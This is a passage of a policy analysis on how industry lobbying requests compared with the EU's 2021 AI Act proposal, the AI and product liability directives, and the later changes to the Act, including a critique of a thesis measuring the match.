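The companies didn't meet their own standard either. Google gave no figures for the harm to small firms in its 2021 comments or in the passages that journalists quoted from its filing, and CCIA gave no examples of fraudulent claims. Small developers would plausibly struggle more than Google with insurance and legal costs. The Commission, however, thought that uncertainty about how existing law applied to AI could raise small firms' costs and put off investors, in which case clearer rules would help them.

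### What became of the rules

The Commission left liability out of the 2021 proposal but planned to address it separately. Its early outline of those plans described a "staged approach" in which new liability rules would complement the AI Act (European Commission, 2021). The European Parliament had already voted in 2020 for a resolution by Axel Voss, a German conservative member, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

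The Commission published its outline in June 2021 and ran a public consultation that ended in January 2022, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product liability in the digital age* (2022). Google's 2021 comments responded to the outline, and CCIA's comments responded to the consultation. In August 2022, CCIA and eight other associations wrote to the Commission asking for "balanced and proportionate" rules, according to CCIA's *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses* (2022).

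On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but it did not include the strict liability that Parliament had wanted. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. CCIA objected to the new Product Liability Directive's wider definition of a product, its broader range of damage and its extension of strict liability.

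The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product whether or not it is built into a device, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Google and CCIA lost the argument over stand-alone software. The directive keeps "defect" as the basis of liability, against vzbv's wishes, but gives vzbv part of what it wanted on proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after sale from updates or learning under their control.

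After the EU passed the new Product Liability Directive, whose wider rules CCIA had resisted, AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* argued that those rules already extended liability to AI and that a second, overlapping law would hinder innovation. The Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme on 11 February 2025 and withdrew it later that year.

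The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Voss, who had campaigned for AI liability rules for years, inferred a different reason, telling the IAPP that the answer "likely" lay in pressure from industry lobbyists. A Commission official instead told a parliamentary committee that the withdrawal was mainly due to difficulties with the file, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

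Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It will apply to products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects will have to rely on other law, such as national rules on fault and discrimination. The AI Liability Directive would have helped such applicants with proof. A study for the European Parliament in July 2025 found that even the two directives together would not have dealt adequately with high-risk AI. The study recommended a separate strict liability law for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

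## How far did the 2021 proposal match what the companies asked for?

The companies got most of what they wanted on who would check high-risk systems. They didn't get a narrow definition of AI, lighter rules on training data or a decision to rely mainly on existing law.

According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission considered a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, a single law for high-risk AI and a single law for all AI. Bitkom, BSA and Google had argued for something close to the sector approach, while Valenti and Beltrà had wanted rules for every risky use. The Commission chose a single law for high-risk AI and replaced the White Paper's label with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.

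Set beside the articles of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the draft law itself, the main requests fared as follows:

| Issue | What companies and associations asked for | What the 2021 proposal contained | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or existing law | Bitkom, BSA, Google: existing law first, additions only for gaps | One new law across sectors | No |
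| Definition of AI | Google: narrower. DIGITALEUROPE: expert group's or OECD's wording | Close to the OECD's wording, plus a list of techniques (Article 3, Annex I) | No for Google, mostly for DIGITALEUROPE |
| High-risk test | DIGITALEUROPE: focus on the use, and weigh likelihood and severity. Bitkom: no sector list without clear criteria | A list of uses, plus safety parts of regulated products (Articles 6 and 7, Annex III) | Mostly |
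| Immaterial harm | Facebook, DIGITALEUROPE: leave it out | Risks to fundamental rights count (Article 7) | No |
| Assessment | Google, DIGITALEUROPE: existing procedures, otherwise self-assessment. Facebook: no outside approval before launch | Existing procedures for products, self-assessment for most listed uses (Article 43) | Mostly |
| Updates | Bitkom: clear rules on which changes need a new assessment | Only a "substantial modification" does (Articles 3 and 43) | Yes |
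| Training data | Google: no mandatory requirements. Bitkom: room to use personal data in bias tests | Strict quality requirements, but sensitive data allowed for bias tests (Article 10) | No for Google, yes for Bitkom |
| Developer or deployer | BSA: deployers assess the impact of each use | Most duties fall on the "provider", the developer (Article 16) | Mostly no |
| Bans | None requested in the filings and summaries described earlier | Four banned practices (Article 5) | Not applicable |

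### Definition and high-risk uses

Article 3 defined AI as software that used a listed technique and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The list included machine learning, but also rule-based systems and statistical methods, so a spreadsheet that forecasts sales might still have qualified. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

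Article 6 classed two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first was AI that was itself a product, or a safety component of one, where EU law already required an outside examiner to assess the product. Some machinery and many medical devices fall into this group. The second was AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. A bank could now tell that its credit scoring was high-risk, which the White Paper had left open. Annex III did not include Facebook's systems for ranking posts.

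The Commission could add uses to Annex III, but only within those eight areas and only if the new use was at least as risky as one already there. It had to consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether people could opt out, and how reversible the result was. These limits made the list fairly close to the closed set of uses DIGITALEUROPE had wanted.

Microsoft's Klynge had asked for different rules and compliance regimes for safety and for fundamental rights. The 2021 proposal met roughly half of that request, because it set different assessment routes for product safety systems and listed uses but the same requirements for both.

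### Who would check

For AI in regulated products, whoever already assessed the product would also check that the AI met the new requirements, much as Google's Walker had suggested. Most of the proposal did not apply to cars and aircraft, but the Commission planned to take the requirements into account when it next wrote technical rules for those products.

For the uses in Annex III, the provider would check its own system. The European Commission described remote biometric identification as the exception, requiring a third-party assessment. But Article 43 let even providers of these systems do their own assessment if they had fully applied official technical standards.

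Under self-assessment, the provider still had to document how it met each requirement, run a quality management system, register the AI system in a public EU database and monitor it after sale. Authorities could demand the documentation later. This was stricter than the GDPR's model, which Facebook had wanted, because the provider had to finish a detailed check before launch. But Facebook's main concern had been outside approval, which self-assessment did not require.

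The European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000, would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and €3,000 to €7,500 of verification, which together equal about 5–9% of the system's cost. An organisation using the system might spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

### Training data and the division of duties

The Commission went further on training data in 2021 than it had in 2020. The White Paper called for data that were sufficiently broad and representative. Article 10 of the proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard no large data set meets.

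The 2021 proposal gave companies some relief. Article 10 let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Bitkom had complained that the GDPR often prevented such processing. The requirements for data, documentation and logs included no explicit duty to keep training data sets. The White Paper had called for reproducible results, but the proposal instead required systems to perform "consistently".

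The proposal put most duties on the provider. The "user", the proposal's word for the deployer, mainly had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and carry out the human oversight the provider had designed. BSA had wanted the deployer to assess the impact in context. But software companies did benefit from the rule that a system's status depended on its provider's stated purpose. A developer selling a general text-analysis service wouldn't have had to treat it as recruitment software just because a customer might use it that way.

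### The bans

Article 5 banned practices that the White Paper hadn't proposed to ban. It banned social scoring by public authorities and AI likely to cause harm by manipulating people subliminally or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities. It also banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to find victims, prevent imminent threats and locate suspects in serious crimes.

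The European Commission noted in its impact assessment that more than 60 NGOs had called for bans in an open letter, and that its own expert group had recommended a ban on social scoring. Business respondents to the White Paper consultation were less interested in restricting biometric identification in public spaces: 30.2% had no opinion, 23.7% would have allowed it in certain cases under conditions, and 22.4% wanted EU guidelines or legislation first.

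The NGOs got only part of what they wanted. The Commission considered and rejected bans on predictive policing and on AI for allocating social security benefits. It also decided against banning the micro-targeting of voters and consumers, because it had just proposed a separate law on online platforms. That decision mattered to advertising companies such as Facebook and Google. The bans the Commission chose had little effect on most software companies. The biometric ban, for instance, covered only law enforcement, so it did not apply to a shop that scanned its customers' faces.

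### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with those of successful employees. Under the White Paper, the software would have been high-risk in any sector, and an outside body could have examined it before launch.

Under the 2021 proposal the tool was still high-risk. Annex III named AI for recruitment, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a commentary on labour law, points out. The company would have had to:

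1. identify the risks, including foreseeable misuse, and reduce them;
2. check that the CVs used for training were representative and look for bias in them;
3. build in logging and a way for a recruiter to overrule the ranking;
4. tell employers how accurate the tool was, including for the groups of people it would rank;
5. assess the tool itself, sign a declaration of conformity and register the tool.

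The 2021 proposal kept most of the requirements but dropped the independent examiner. If past managers had favoured men, the company's own staff would have had to notice that the training data had taught its hiring tool to do the same. A regulator might have caught the mistake later, but probably only after the tool had ranked real applicants.

The case is harder if nobody sold the tool for recruitment. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) describes a restaurant that uses a text-analysis service to find praise in customer reviews and then to search CVs for key words. The service's developer may not know about the second use. On one reading of the proposal, the restaurant would have become the provider and taken on all of a provider's duties, which it would be badly equipped to carry out. IBM thought the Commission intended roughly this for firms that turned general tools into high-risk systems,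 but wanted the Commission to state it clearly in Article 28.

### Did the companies cause the matches?

The Commission had limited its proposed requirements to high-risk uses before it asked for comments on the White Paper, so the responses can't have caused the 2021 proposal's risk-based approach. They may have encouraged the Commission to keep that limit, since most respondents who discussed it were in favour.

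Companies may have influenced the proposal before the White Paper. The European Commission traced the requirements for high-risk systems to the 2019 ethics guidelines of its expert group. The group had 52 members and revised the guidelines after more than 500 submissions. Over 350 organisations then tested a checklist based on them. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) mentions that it took part in the group, and IBM also contributed. Microsoft (2019) sent detailed comments on the checklist three months before the White Paper appeared. Companies therefore had access, but this doesn't show which sentences they changed, and the group also included academics and campaigners.

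If the companies influenced the proposal, it was most likely on self-assessment, where the Commission moved towards their position after the consultation. In 2020 the Commission had leaned towards using outside examiners. Among respondents with a view on enforcement, more than half favoured self-assessment before launch and enforcement by authorities afterwards. The Commission noted that this view was especially common among business associations, and it then proposed almost exactly this arrangement for most of the uses in Annex III.

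However, the Commission gave other reasons for its choice. It argued that regulation was at an early stage, that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". Outside bodies would need time to build capacity. The Commission also had a model in EU product law, which already let the makers of many products do their own checks. Judging from the published documents, officials could have reached this conclusion without any lobbying, or they could have taken the point about capacity from Bitkom, which had warned of bottlenecks.

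The Commission recorded that respondents "mostly requested a narrow, clear and precise definition" of AI, but it then proposed a broad one. This and the stricter wording on training data suggest that the Commission did not simply do what respondents asked.

Other institutions pressed the Commission too. In October 2020 the leaders of the member states asked it to determine clearly which AI uses were high-risk, and the European Parliament sent it a complete draft law on AI ethics. In December the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a negative opinion on the first version of the impact assessment, which the Commission then revised substantially. The text of the law was still changing in the final weeks. Wolters Kluwer notes that the published version, unlike a leaked draft, explicitly covered self-employed and platform workers.

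Some organisations claimed some credit for the proposal. CIPL (2021), a data policy think tank with corporate members, was "pleased to see" that it incorporated several of its recommendations. That is evidence of a match, but a think tank has an interest in telling its members that its work influenced the proposal. Dated records of meetings would be better evidence, because they could be compared with successive drafts. The Commission's memorandum mentions workshops and events with stakeholders, but doesn't identify who attended or what they asked for.

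### An attempt to measure the match

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026) compares the position papers with the White Paper and the AI Act of 2024. Lake started with 440 papers, dropped 114 that were too short or not in English, and used a computer to search the remaining 326 for words linked to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or certification. From this he measured how much each paper emphasised each theme. He then sorted the papers into six clusters by their emphasis and measured how closely each cluster resembled first the White Paper and then the Act.

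Every cluster resembled the Act less than it had resembled the White Paper. The resemblance fell least for a cluster concerned with technical governance, such as standards and oversight, more for one concerned with rights, and most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented clusters. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented cluster. Lake concluded that demands survive when lawyers can turn them into enforceable duties, and that this explains the pattern better than lobbying power does.

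This result doesn't establish that industry lost, because the method counts topics and mostly ignores which side a paper took. "We oppose a ban" and "we demand a ban" would both count as emphasis on bans. A company could write at length about costs, get the self-assessment it wanted, and still see its measured alignment fall. This is because the Act contains more about procedures than about costs, as almost any law would compared with a policy paper.

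Lake also reports in the thesis that about 9% of sentences expressed a codable belief, yet his appendix implies that around half of the sentences in a typical paper matched a rule. In the caption of his main chart, he treats a negative change as closer alignment, but in the text he treats it as a loss.

Lake didn't measure the 2021 proposal. He states that the patterns "emerge already in the Commission's proposal", but his data contain only the White Paper and the final Act, which followed three years of negotiation over the proposal. He is clear that similarity doesn't demonstrate influence. His appendix quotes the opening of IBM's June 2020 submission, which confirms that IBM responded to the White Paper, but the quoted lines describe only the company's size and clients.

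### What the companies still wanted

The Commission had received 304 comments on the proposal by 6 August 2021, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. IBM supported the risk-based approach and the bans, but it wanted a narrower definition of AI, because the proposed one could cover a GPS system. It also wanted an explicit exemption for general-purpose tools, many of which it sold. It argued that not every use of AI in human resources was high-risk, that nobody could guarantee error-free data, and that a developer couldn't ensure that users would "fully understand" a system. It asked the Commission to remove the authorities' right to see source code and to allow more than 24 months before the rules applied.

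Microsoft wanted the law to add a "deployer" category with its own duties and to put responsibility on whoever was closest to the people a system might affect. It also found many requirements too prescriptive and preferred rules about outcomes and processes. These requests are partly reasonable, since a restaurant using Microsoft's software to screen CVs knows it is doing so, while Microsoft may not. They would also have moved work from large suppliers to their customers, as BSA's 2020 scheme would have.

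### What changed later

Parliament and the member states granted several of these requests. The Council of the EU (2021), which represents the member states' governments, had rewritten the classification rules in Article 6 by November 2021. The 2024 Act defines AI more narrowly, based on a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. This definition is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Data sets now have to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and the people overseeing a system have to understand it "properly" rather than "fully". The Act also replaces "user" with "deployer", as Microsoft had suggested, and requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

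IBM got part of what it wanted on human resources. Under Article 6, a system for a listed use can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so it would help the seller of the CV-ranking tool little. *Recital 57*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that recruitment remains high-risk. The provider still assesses its own system.

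Some later changes went against what the companies had asked for. The Act added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind of product that IBM and BSA had wanted to keep largely outside the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. That would give companies far more time than the 24 months IBM had thought too short. According to *EU AI Act, Simplified*, an independent information site, two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, and generative AI systems already on the market must mark their output from the same date.
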